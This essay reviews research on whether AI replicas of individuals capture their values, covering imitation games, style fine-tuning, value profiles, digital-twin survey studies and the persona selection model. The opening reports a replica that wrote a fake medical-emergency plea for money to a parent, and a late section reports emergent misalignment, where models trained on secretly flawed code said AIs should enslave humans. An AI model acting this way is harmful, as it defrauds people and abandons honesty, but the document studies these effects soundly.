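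Another of their demonstrations separates a person's voice from their goals more clearly. They prompted a replica that had access to someone's memories to ask for money. It wrote to "mom" about a concussion, a damaged car and more than $2,000 in medical bills, all of them invented. Many models refused when the researchers asked for this directly, but requested money once the prompt included a payment handle. The person being imitated presumably did not want to cheat a parent. The replica had that person's voice and memories, but its goal came from the prompt.

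### Why the Personal Imitation Game settles little

Wellyanto and colleagues compared their replica of one author with people imitating him. In each of ten rounds, a friend of the author chatted with the replica and with another friend who was pretending to be him. The judge believed that one of the two was the author and the other an impostor, and picked the replica as the author in 7 of the 10 rounds. In another 20 rounds, the replica competed against the author himself, and the judges picked the author 13 times.

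These results don't establish that the replica is more convincing than a friend or less convincing than the author. A judge guessing at random would choose the replica over the friend at least 7 times out of 10 about 17% of the time, and the author over the replica at least 13 times out of 20 about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval is 40% to 89% for how often judges would choose the replica over the friend, so the replica could be much more convincing than a friend or somewhat less so. The interval for choosing the author over the replica is 43% to 82%, so the two could be equally convincing. The study also covers only one author, who was typing in two chats at once during the rounds against his replica.

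The judges' explanations are more informative than the scores. In an earlier study with only human players, most groups relied on word choice, habits such as typos and emojis, and signs of conscientiousness and extraversion. They rarely mentioned values or preferences. The players had little reason to bring these up, since they were discussing problems such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. A replica could therefore do well at this game without having any of the values of the person it imitates.

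Some of the replica's mistakes were stylistic, such as using too many emojis or a catchphrase too early in the conversation. Others were closer to motivation. One judge called a player incompetent, got no reaction, and became suspicious because the author would have argued. Another thought the author would have been more proactive. Wellyanto and colleagues note that their prompt may have caused this behavior, since it included an instruction to stay on topic. It is therefore unclear whether the model failed to learn the author's combativeness from the message archive or the instructions suppressed it.

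### How well style can be copied on its own

Novelists provide a harder test of style, because trained readers can compare an imitation with the original. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained each copy to reproduce its author's original passages from the descriptions.

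For the test, each fine-tuned model received a description of a passage that it had not seen in training and wrote its own version. Writers from leading American creative writing programmes did the same. Expert readers from the same programmes then saw an AI version and a human version beside the original, without knowing which was which, and chose the one closer to the author's style. (No one judged their own work.)

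When models had only a prompt with sample passages and a description of the style, the experts strongly preferred the human imitations, with an odds ratio of 0.16 for the AI. After fine-tuning, the odds ratio was 8.16 in the AI's favour, meaning the experts chose it about 74% of the time. How much an author had published made almost no difference. A companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports a similar reversal. Experts preferred human writing to prompted models' writing in 82.7% of cases, but preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing in 62%. Many of the writers interviewed afterwards had lost confidence in their own taste.

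The comparison was with other people imitating the author, so it shows that fine-tuning can copy a distinctive style better than skilled humans can, but not that the models write as well as the author. It also doesn't show whether the models picked up the author's values, because the descriptions supplied the content both in training and in the test. An author's decision to have one character forgive another may reflect a good deal about what the author cares about, but the model received that decision as an instruction.

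Suppose an engineer trained a model in the same way on Ruth's emails. Given "refuse the logo", it would write a short, lower-case refusal signed "r". Given "accept the logo", it would write an equally convincing acceptance. (Training on a style might also shift the views a model expresses, but a test that fixes the content cannot detect this.)

### Eight people's moral judgments

Comparing a model's verdicts with the person's, regardless of wording, would be a test closer to values. In *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs*, Lee and Goldwasser (2025) used data from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They took the eight most active commenters, each with at least 1,782 recorded verdicts, and tried to predict whether each would find the behaviour in a new story acceptable.

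They scored the predictions by macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts. Each F1 score combines how often predictions of that verdict are correct with how many of the true cases they identify. This matters because two of the commenters judged the behaviour unacceptable less than 8% of the time. A program that always predicted "acceptable" for them would be right in over 92% of cases, but its macro F1 would be only about 48 out of 100.

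Lee and Goldwasser first fine-tuned separate small language models for each commenter. The best type of model scored 70.9 across all eight commenters. But for the two lenient commenters, all but one type scored between 48 and 56, little better than always predicting "acceptable". Those models had apparently learned how often each commenter condemned people, but not much about which situations led them to do so.

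Their own method, SOLAR, changes GPT-4o's prompt and leaves its weights as they are. A language model first lists the values in conflict in each story and records which one the commenter favoured. SOLAR then finds five of the commenter's past comments on similar conflicts and adds them to the prompt. For a story about refusing to pay for a daughter's wedding, an ordinary search would return comments about other weddings. A search by values might also return comments on disputes about money or family obligations, which could reveal more about why the commenter took a side.

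SOLAR scored 78.1, but GPT-4o still scored 72.2 when Lee and Goldwasser gave it comments by random other people. Most of SOLAR's success therefore doesn't depend on knowing the commenter, because GPT-4o's own judgment often matches what most people would say. They repeated the test on stories where fewer than 70% of commenters agreed. SOLAR's score fell to 60.6, and the score with random people's comments fell to 52.7. Information about the person added about eight points on these stories, compared with six in the full test.

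This is some evidence that a record of past trade-offs helps a model predict new ones. The fine-tuned models were far smaller than GPT-4o, so this isn't a clean comparison between fine-tuning and prompting. The best fine-tuned model scored 60.0 on the controversial stories, almost as high as SOLAR and higher than GPT-4o with ordinary retrieval. No one asked the commenters whether the language model had attributed the right values to them.

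A replica of Ruth could also seem faithful without having learned anything about her. If she mostly makes sensible decisions, a general model that gives sensible answers will agree with her most of the time. How well the replica matches her decisions where sensible people disagree shows whether it has learned anything about her in particular.

### Separating a value from a surface feature

Even on controversial cases, a model might predict well by relying on something that happens to accompany the person's value. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to detect this. In its example, the user of a healthcare assistant always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, and these doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that has learned the user's value would recommend any doctor who explains the options well,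 while one that has learned the coincidence would recommend family doctors, even those who explain little.

The experiment creates such coincidences on purpose and then removes them. In one item, a user chooses between AI tools for reviewing legal contracts. One tool tries to avoid harming the people involved, and also adapts to how the user works with it. The other corrects its past errors and behaves the same way regardless of the user. In every example the model sees, the user picks a tool of the first kind. The test then swaps the surface features:

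| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, where the user always picks the first option | Avoids harm, adapts to the user | Corrects past errors, never adapts |
| Test | Avoids harm, never adapts | Corrects past errors, adapts to the user |

A model that has learned the user's concern about harm should predict the first option, and one that has learned the user's liking for adaptive tools should predict the second. Ashkinaze and colleagues ran this test with 11 values, 20 pairs of surface features and eight areas of life, and measured how often each model chose the option with the user's value. Random guessing would score 0.50.

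The average across nine models was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.50, so the models usually followed the surface feature. Showing them 40 examples instead of five made no real difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. Telling the models to follow the user's underlying values raised the average only to 0.33. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 0.25, apparently because the models often mentioned the surface features in their reasoning. Results varied by value, from well below the average for keeping promises (fidelity) to 0.51 for tradition.

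The models failed to work out which value a user preferred from the user's choices, although they could recognise the values themselves. When told which value the user preferred, they picked the matching option 95% of the time, slightly more often than people did. They were also nearly always right when asked to match each option to its combination of value and surface feature.

The score measures which explanation a model favours when the evidence fits more than one, so a score below 0.50 does not necessarily mean the model is wrong. The users are invented, and the examples fit a liking for adaptive tools and a concern about harm equally well, just as Martin's record fits both honesty and fear of gossip. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value is not always reasonable, since surface features are easier to see and values don't always guide decisions. None of their validation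 studies gave people the main test, so we don't know how often a person would have followed the value. Still, the instruction to follow underlying values removed most of the ambiguity about the task, and it barely helped.

The perfect coincidence is also a worst case, because a real record would usually contain exceptions. If every donor Ruth turned down had sent a glossy brochure, a replica might start refusing donors who send them, but one accepted donor with a brochure would be evidence against that rule. The models also date from spring 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

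The models learned from examples in the prompt, without any fine-tuning, as the forum post *Do LLMs Learn Our Preferences or Just Our Behaviors?* points out. The result therefore applies most directly to prompted replicas, including those that retrieve old messages and rely on the model to infer what they have in common. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples might favour either the value or the surface feature, a question Ashkinaze and colleagues leave to future work.

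### Writing the values down

If models can act on a value when told about it but have trouble inferring it, an engineer could describe the person's values in the prompt. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such a description leaves out, using people's ratings of opinions, moral questions and offensive messages. One language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a short profile of the values behind them. A second model then predicted the person's remaining ratings from the profile, the ratings the first model had read, demographic facts, or no information about the person.

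Let *L* be the average loss on the remaining ratings, calculated from the probability that the model gave to each true answer, as in the training formula for Ruth's emails. The share of useful information that the profile keeps is:

$$\frac{L_{\text{nothing}} - L_{\text{profile}}}{L_{\text{nothing}} - L_{\text{ratings}}}$$

If the loss were 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with the original ratings and 0.85 with the profile, the profile would keep 75% of the reduction in loss. On the four large datasets, profiles kept more than 70%. The original ratings generally predicted better than profiles, and profiles better than demographics, although demographics beat profiles on a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation is a strong predictor. Combining profiles with demographics usually predicted better than either alone.

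A profile can predict well even when a group of people share it. Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups and gave everyone in a group the same profile. On two of the four datasets, eight shared profiles predicted about as well as one for each person. On the other two, shared profiles lost much more of the information. A replica that uses a shared profile might have the values of a type of person, which would be enough for most survey questions but perhaps not for the county's offer to Ruth.

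In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used responses to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, politics and trust. They prompted language models to act as 14 sociological experts, each summarising one part of a respondent's answers. Replicas prompted with these summaries then filled in the same survey for 480 people, and their answers leaned the same way as the people's own 90.8% of the time.

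That figure mostly shows that the summaries preserved the answers, since they were written from the same survey. In a better test, the replica had to predict one hidden area of values from the others, and the expert summaries improved accuracy by 5.3% over a method that only restates the survey answers. Because a survey contains hardly any of a person's own wording, a replica built this way could probably express someone's values without sounding like them.

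An accurate profile matters only if it influences what the model writes. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) took 152 people's answers to a standard questionnaire covering 19 values and had a model write advice for them on dilemmas in which values conflict. Another model rated how strongly the advice expressed each value. The researchers then compared the ranking of values in the advice with the person's own ranking, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

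The correlation was 0.131 with no information about the person and 0.133 with demographic facts. It rose to 0.292 with the full profile of 19 values, and to 0.372 when the prompt named only the two most relevant values, along with relevant ones to play down. A short description chosen for the question may therefore work better than a long one. The best method combined this short prompt with fine-tuning for each of the chosen values and reached 0.522. The fine-tuning used contrasting answers that did or didn't express a value, and none of the person's own words.

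These numbers describe the values expressed in the advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not try to predict the person's choices. The effect was also small in human readers' ratings of the targeted values, which were 4.62 on a six-point scale with the short prompt and 4.44 without it.

The methods worked least well for people who put power, status, achievement or wealth first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect these priorities conflict with the model's cautious and considerate defaults. If so, a replica of a ruthless executive would tend to be kinder than the executive, even if its prompt accurately described the executive's values.

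## How well replicas predict a person's choices in new situations

If a replica has inherited someone's values, it should choose as they would in situations that the data about them doesn't cover. Researchers test this by asking people and their replicas the same new questions. They have done so with several thousand people, mostly using prompted replicas and survey questions. How impressive the results look depends heavily on how the researchers score them.

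### Three ways to score a prediction

Suppose Ruth and three other food bank directors rate how acceptable it is to print sponsors' logos on food parcels, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). For answers on a scale like this, a common measure of raw accuracy is:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{average distance between the replica's answer and the person's}}{\text{width of the scale}}$$

The scale is 6 points wide, so a replica that misses by 1 point scores 0.83. When the options have no order, accuracy is the share of the replica's answers that match the person's.

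Researchers often divide a replica's accuracy by the person's self-consistency, which is how well the person's later answers match their earlier ones, scored in the same way. Another measure, correlation across people, compares the replicas' answers with the people's answers on one question at a time. It is 1 if the replicas' answers rise and fall exactly in step with the people's from one person to the next, and 0 if they are unrelated.

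| | Ruth | Sam | Ines | Tom | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by self-consistency | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' first answers | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | | | |
| Directors' answers a month later | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Replicas that all give the average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Replicas that are one point too high | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

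The replicas that all give the average answer are as accurate as the directors themselves, so dividing their accuracy by the directors' self-consistency gives them a perfect score. But they contain no information about how the four directors differ. Only the correlation shows this (by convention, it counts as zero when the replicas' answers don't vary). The replicas that answer one point too high are less accurate, but they correctly rank Ruth as the strictest and Tom as the most relaxed.

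### Two-hour interviews with a thousand people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes replicas of 1,052 American adults. An AI voice interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family. They also played five economic games for real money, including the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. Two weeks later they repeated the survey and games so that the researchers could measure how consistent each person's own answers and choices were.

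In the current version of the paper, the replicas are prompted and run on Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers removed survey questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, and withheld each person's answer to the question the replica was predicting.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers that match | Average miss in the games, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, or average choice in the games | 59.3% | 0.28 |
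| Replica with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Replica with the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Replica with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

On the survey, the best replicas reached about 92% of self-consistency. Giving everyone the most common answer already reaches 75%, so a more informative measure is how much of the remaining gap the replicas closed, which was two-thirds. They had clearly learned something about the individuals.

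Replicas seem to predict a person's answers from what the person said in the interview, and hardly at all from how they said it. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one survey question in ten, and enough information to infer the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Such inferences are useful but don't require a model of what the person wants.

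The games bear more directly on motivation than the survey does, because generosity costs the player money. Here the interviews did not help, and no prompted replica predicted choices reliably better than the average choice did. People's own choices changed by 0.21 on average between the two sessions, which left less room for improvement than on the survey, but the replicas closed none of the remaining gap.

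### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at Columbia University, ran a broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used replicas of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. Each replica ran on GPT-4.1 with the person's answers in the prompt. The team invited these people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job, and ran the same studies on the replicas.

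| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full personal record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a seven-point scale, these accuracies amount to an average miss of about 1.5 points with the full record and 1.6 points with no personal information. The full record was not significantly more accurate than demographic facts. It did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. (The correlation without personal data is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

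When replicas predicted people's sense of lacking control, adding the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The replicas became much better at identifying who felt less in control than others, but barely better at predicting the number each person would choose.

Peng and colleagues identified five distortions in the replicas' answers. They call the most basic one insufficient individuation. Answers varied less between replicas than between people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the average replica was closer to the underlying model's generic answer than to its own source person's. When replicas departed from the generic answer, they leaned towards stereotypes, and their answers were closer to what the model predicted from demographic facts alone than to what the person said. The replicas also showed a representation bias, as they were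 more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

The other two distortions were ideological bias and hyper-rationality. The bias was that replicas trusted other people more than their source persons did and were more comfortable with hiring by algorithm. They were hyper-rational in that they knew more facts and made fewer of the usual errors of judgment. They still showed some human biases in famous experiments, probably because the training text describes the results. For example, they tended to stick with a preselected option in a classic study of such defaults, but not in a new one. A replica's score on a well-known experiment may therefore overstate how well it would predict a person's choices in a new situation.

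*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found a similar pattern with other models. Accuracy across 17 tasks was between 67.8% and 72.0%, but most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30. In one scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, in part because harm they cause by acting feels worse than harm they allow. Replicas built on five of the models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. A hyper-rational replica loses this reluctance to act, whether the reluctance is a mistake or reflects something people care about. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour alone cannot settle which it is.

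### Why the results seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Peng and colleagues note that Park's team reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person. A replica that contains no information about the person can still get a high correlation this way, because nearly everyone gives higher answers to some questions than to others.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared replicas in four public datasets with a program that predicts the average answer of the other participants for everyone. The program was more accurate in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. One dataset came from Toubia and colleagues, who had reported high accuracy relative to self-consistency for their replicas, which Peng's team later tested. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction, those replicas reached 89.0% of self-consistency, while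 the average answer reached 92.6%.

Scoring can't explain everything. The four datasets did not include Park's, and the replicas in the current version of Park's paper beat the most common answer by 13.5 percentage points. Those replicas ran on a newer model, but Peng's team saw no real improvement when it tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A more likely reason is that Park's interviews covered much the same ground as the General Social Survey, whereas Peng's participants faced new tasks that were less related to their earlier answers.

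Ahn and colleagues' analysis supports this. They split a person's answer to a question into four parts:

$$\text{answer} = \text{question average} + \text{person's general tendency} + \text{person's reaction to this question} + \text{noise}$$

Ruth rated logos 3, and the average rating was 4. If she usually answers half a point above the others, we would expect her to give a 4.5, so her reaction to this particular question is −1.5, assuming no noise. Someone's values would show up mostly in these reactions, and much less in a general tendency to choose high numbers, because values determine what a person cares about unusually much or little.

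To separate stable reactions to particular questions from noise, Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that participants had answered twice. These reactions made up 54.8% of the variation around each question's average answer, general tendencies made up 6.4%, and noise made up the rest. People therefore differ in lasting ways that a replica could in principle predict. The replicas recovered only about a tenth of the stable reactions, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

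The replicas did much better on ten questions about support for policies than on the other questions, although people's reactions were about equally stable in both sets. This fits the idea that replicas can predict an opinion when the record contains related opinions. It does not show whether the records lacked relevant information on the other questions or the models failed to use it, though both are probably true. Using the same records, a simple statistical model trained on other participants' answers to the same question explained two to three times as much of the variation as the replicas did. But when Peng's team trained a conventional machine-learning program in a similar way, on up to 650 people's answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29.

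Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, got much higher correlations from an existing survey. They took 500 people from a long-running German household panel, gave three open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) up to 766 of each person's answers, and had the models predict another 183. The best accuracy was 78.8% and the best correlation was 0.590. Giving the models the full record instead of demographic facts raised accuracy by an average of about 5 percentage points, and correlation by about 0.22. With no personal information, accuracy was 65% to 66%.

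However, these researchers chose the held-out questions at random from the same survey, and only 3.8% of them were about attitudes, values or personality. Many more were about migration, housing, work or income. It is easier to predict someone's rent from the size of their home than to predict their response to a moral dilemma from anything in a questionnaire. The high correlation is good evidence that a replica can fill in missing facts about a person's life, but weak evidence that it can predict what the person would do in a new situation.

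### When a person learns something new

A person's values should also help predict how they will change their mind. Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HugAgent* with 54 people and three policy topics: healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning. Each participant filled in a questionnaire and explained their views to a chatbot. Models then predicted what the person currently believed and how their opinion would change if the facts were different. One question was how someone would feel about surveillance if the footage were kept for only two days and viewed only after a problem.

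| | Current beliefs | Beliefs after a change in the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Best model | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The same people two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

For changed beliefs, an answer counted as correct if it was within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale. The best model closed more than 60% of the gap between the most-common-answer baseline and people's self-consistency on current beliefs, but less than 40% on changed beliefs. These proportions are rough because the self-consistency figures come from only 13 people.

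The models erred mainly by predicting that opinions would not change. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether someone's opinion would change. When it did detect a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time. A replica with this fault would keep repeating a person's old opinion even after learning something that would have changed that person's mind.

Longer interviews were not a reliable remedy. More of the conversation seemed to help with current beliefs, by up to 5.2 percentage points, though the sample was too small to be sure. For changed beliefs, accuracy stayed within one point of where it started. Li and colleagues found that many people gave their decisive reasons early on, and that later exchanges elaborated on them without helping the prediction. The extra text could even do harm, because on two of the topics it made the model more confident in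 its wrong answers. A long interview probably covers more opinions, which is useful for predicting what someone already thinks. Predicting a change requires finding the one or two reasons on which the opinion depends. (Park's team also found that length mattered little: removing 80% of the interview cost 2.3 percentage points on the survey.)

Li and colleagues ran another test that bears more directly on values, since someone who cares a lot about autonomy might be expected to show it on both healthcare and surveillance. They gave GPT-4o a person's interview about one topic and asked it to predict the same person's views on another. Accuracy on current beliefs fell from 74.7% to 58.6%, almost exactly what the model achieved with demographic facts alone. Accuracy on changed beliefs fell from 63.1% to 44.6%, compared with 39.8% for demographic facts.

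Li and colleagues conclude that the models match related statements within a topic rather than build a consistent picture of the person. That seems plausible, but nobody tested whether a friend could infer a person's views on zoning from a conversation about healthcare. People's views on separate policies may be only loosely related.

### Training on human decisions

Fine-tuning on real decisions might work better than prompting, which recovers so little. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest attempt, Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than ten million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. It also predicted answers in a study of logical reasoning,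 although its training data contained no such studies.

Centaur models a population, and its simulated runs reproduce the range of strategies that people use. It can adjust to a participant's earlier choices in the same experiment, but it has no record of their life or opinions. When Peng's team used Centaur as the underlying model for replicas of particular people, it did worse than GPT-4.1.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, the same research group (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether personal details improve such predictions. They assembled experiments with 208,021 participants and added details such as age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores to the prompts. The effect on individual predictions was negligible, between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. These details contain much less information than a two-hour interview, but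 many researchers build simulated people from this sort of information.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, studied a choice closer to a value trade-off. People and language models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, knowing only a few facts such as each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The models mostly agreed with people when one patient had the stronger case on every factor, but often weighed the factors differently when they conflicted. For example, people generally gave more weight to youth than to light drinking, while many models did the opposite. Some models based their choices on a single factor. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of how ill that patient was or how much they drank.

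The researchers then fine-tuned four models on decisions from 132 people, using 30 decisions from each and testing on another 10. The best model's accuracy rose from 58.0% to 76.7%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The model learned how this group of people tended to weigh age against drinking, but because the researchers pooled everyone's decisions, it learned one set of priorities for all 132. Putting a few of a person's decisions in the prompt did not recover that person's individual preferences.

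The fine-tuned models also failed to learn when people find a choice too hard. In a version where participants could flip a coin instead of choosing, the models learned to flip it fairly often. But more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. If Ruth were torn about the county's offer, a replica with this fault might accept it without hesitation.

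Fine-tuning the survey replicas gives mixed results. Park's team trained an open-weight model on other participants' records and their answers to the target questions, which raised its survey accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. Because the model trained on the same questions it was tested on, this doesn't establish that it would do better on new ones. In the games, the fine-tuned model predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. Ahn and colleagues found that two other models captured less of people's reactions to particular questions after fine-tuning. In one of them, the spread of answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the replicas mostly didn't differ from each other in the ways the real people did.

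### Stated values and costly choices

Most of these studies measured stated opinions, which a replica can predict from related opinions in the record. Predicting them accurately is weak evidence of how a replica would spend a budget, because a person or a model can describe a value without acting on it.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found such a gap in language models. The researchers gave models various personas, then compared their questionnaire answers with their behaviour on separate tasks. The personas made the models' self-descriptions more stable in three-quarters of model-task combinations, but generally did not bring the models' behaviour into line with those descriptions. A prompted replica of Ruth might therefore describe her priorities accurately every time and still not follow them when it has to choose.

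Park and colleagues suggest that the interviews are part of the problem in the economic games. People describe how they see themselves and what they value, but this may not show how they behave when money or reputation is at stake. Park and colleagues cite research in which concern for reputation increased generosity most among people who were otherwise fairly selfish. They propose asking people how they would divide money between themselves and others, which might help a replica predict who is generous even when nobody is watching.

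Martin, the financial adviser, would pose the same difficulty. In a two-hour interview, he would probably call himself honest whatever his real motive, and a replica could accurately repeat that answer on any survey.

These studies made almost all their replicas of particular people by prompting, and they trained their fine-tuned models on data from many people at once. None fine-tuned a model on only one person's record and then tested it on choices that required that person to give something up. Their results are therefore a better guide to a bot like Allaire's than to a model trained on fifteen years of Ruth's emails.

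## How a model fills in a character from style and scattered facts

Ruth's emails don't show whether she would accept the county's offer, but a replica trained on them will still give an answer. The values behind that answer have to come from somewhere else, and one likely source is pretraining on text by millions of people. The model can treat Ruth's emails as clues to what sort of person wrote them, and fill in the rest of her character from similar people.

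### From evidence to character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the theory behind this idea. In one example, a version of Claude that had only been through pretraining completes a story. A woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write such a story, a model needs some representation of what each character wants.

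In the formal version of the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a distribution over characters, and each later training example serves as evidence about which one is speaking. Characters who would have given that answer gain probability, and the others lose it. Marks and colleagues apply this to the Assistant, but fine-tuning on one person's messages uses the same kind of training, so the theory should cover replicas too. The update follows Bayes' rule:

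$$p(\text{character} \mid \text{messages}) \propto p(\text{character}) \times p(\text{messages} \mid \text{character})$$

Suppose the model starts with only three candidates for the author of Ruth's emails. One is the polite Assistant. The second is a food bank director who wants to feed as many people as possible, and the third is a founder who wants above all to stay independent. Let the chance of writing a clipped, lower-case email about a delivery be 0.001 for the Assistant and 0.1 for each of the other two. With invented starting probabilities, the update goes like this:

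| | Before training | After one email | After two emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 90% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| Director who wants to feed the most people | 8% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Founder who wants to stay independent | 2% | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Two emails are enough to rule out the Assistant, but two thousand more like them would leave the odds between the other two characters at four to one. Those odds come entirely from pretraining, where the text contained more directors of the first kind. If the replica acts out a character drawn from this distribution, it will accept the county's offer about 80% of the time. The odds can change only with an email that one of the two characters is more likely to write than the other. If Ruth once turned down a merger in words that were four times as likely to come from the founder, the odds would become even.

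This account simplifies real training. Marks and colleagues claim only that post-training can be viewed as such an update, and they leave open how much of a model's behaviour its persona explains. They also stress that the result is still a distribution over personas, so a replica could behave like the director in one conversation and the founder in the next, depending on what else is in its input.

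The evidence can also come from what other people write about the person. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and others, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. A newspaper profile that calls Ruth fiercely independent might therefore influence her replica's decisions as well as its descriptions of her.

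### Narrow training, broad changes

Some of the best evidence for this theory comes from experiments that did not involve copying a person. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but its behavior also changed in ways with no obvious connection to programming. It said that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested that a bored user try expired medicine. On a set of selected questions, it gave such answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

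The same insecure code did not have this effect when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the perceived intent behind the code. This fits the persona selection model well, because someone who secretly puts flaws in a customer's software is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways, whereas someone who writes flawed code for a class is not.

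This kind of inference can be reasonable and still give a replica the wrong character. Suppose Martin, the financial adviser, habitually rounds up his fees without telling clients. Training on emails that show this could make a generally dishonest character more probable, and his replica might then lie to the dying client, even though Martin himself may be incapable of that lie.

Marks and colleagues describe two more results from Betley's group in which models supplied facts and behavior absent from their training data. A model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38. Another model, trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, behaved like the evil Terminator of the first when told that the year was 1984, the year in which the first film is set.

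The same group trained a model on 90 facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and none identified him, but the model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. Here, scattered facts led to one particular individual, which was possible because the pretraining text contains so much about him. It contains nothing about Ruth. (A prompt can also supply the facts. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses this method among others to test whether a historical character affects what a model represents as true, or only what it writes.)

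Style alone may be enough to suggest a character. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini took 848 passages of an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and rewrote them in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. It then rated almost all the new passages politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. After fine-tuning on these passages, GPT-4.1 scored significantly more authoritarian than before over ten runs of a political test. The effect was smaller but still present when half the training passages were Wallace's originals.

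One reader asked how this differed from subliminal learning, in which one model passes traits to another through data that seem unrelated to them. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training text, and when told to sound like Trump, it may also have drawn on other things it associates with him, which could have left traces that no human reader would notice. The reader suggested repeating the test with models from different families, because such traces rarely pass between them. The explanation may also be simpler, since boasts and insults convey an attitude to authority even in a passage about beetles, and a check for left-wing or right-wing bias could easily miss it. Training on passages that people had rewritten would deal with the hidden traces but not with the attitude conveyed by the style.

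A model may also infer a different character from the one a person would expect. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. Terry expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both moved well away from the original model's political beliefs, but they usually gave similar answers. Perhaps both sets of training data suggested a keen sports fan, and the region made little difference. If so, an engineer who gives a replica an innocent fact about its source person cannot easily predict what else the model will infer from it.

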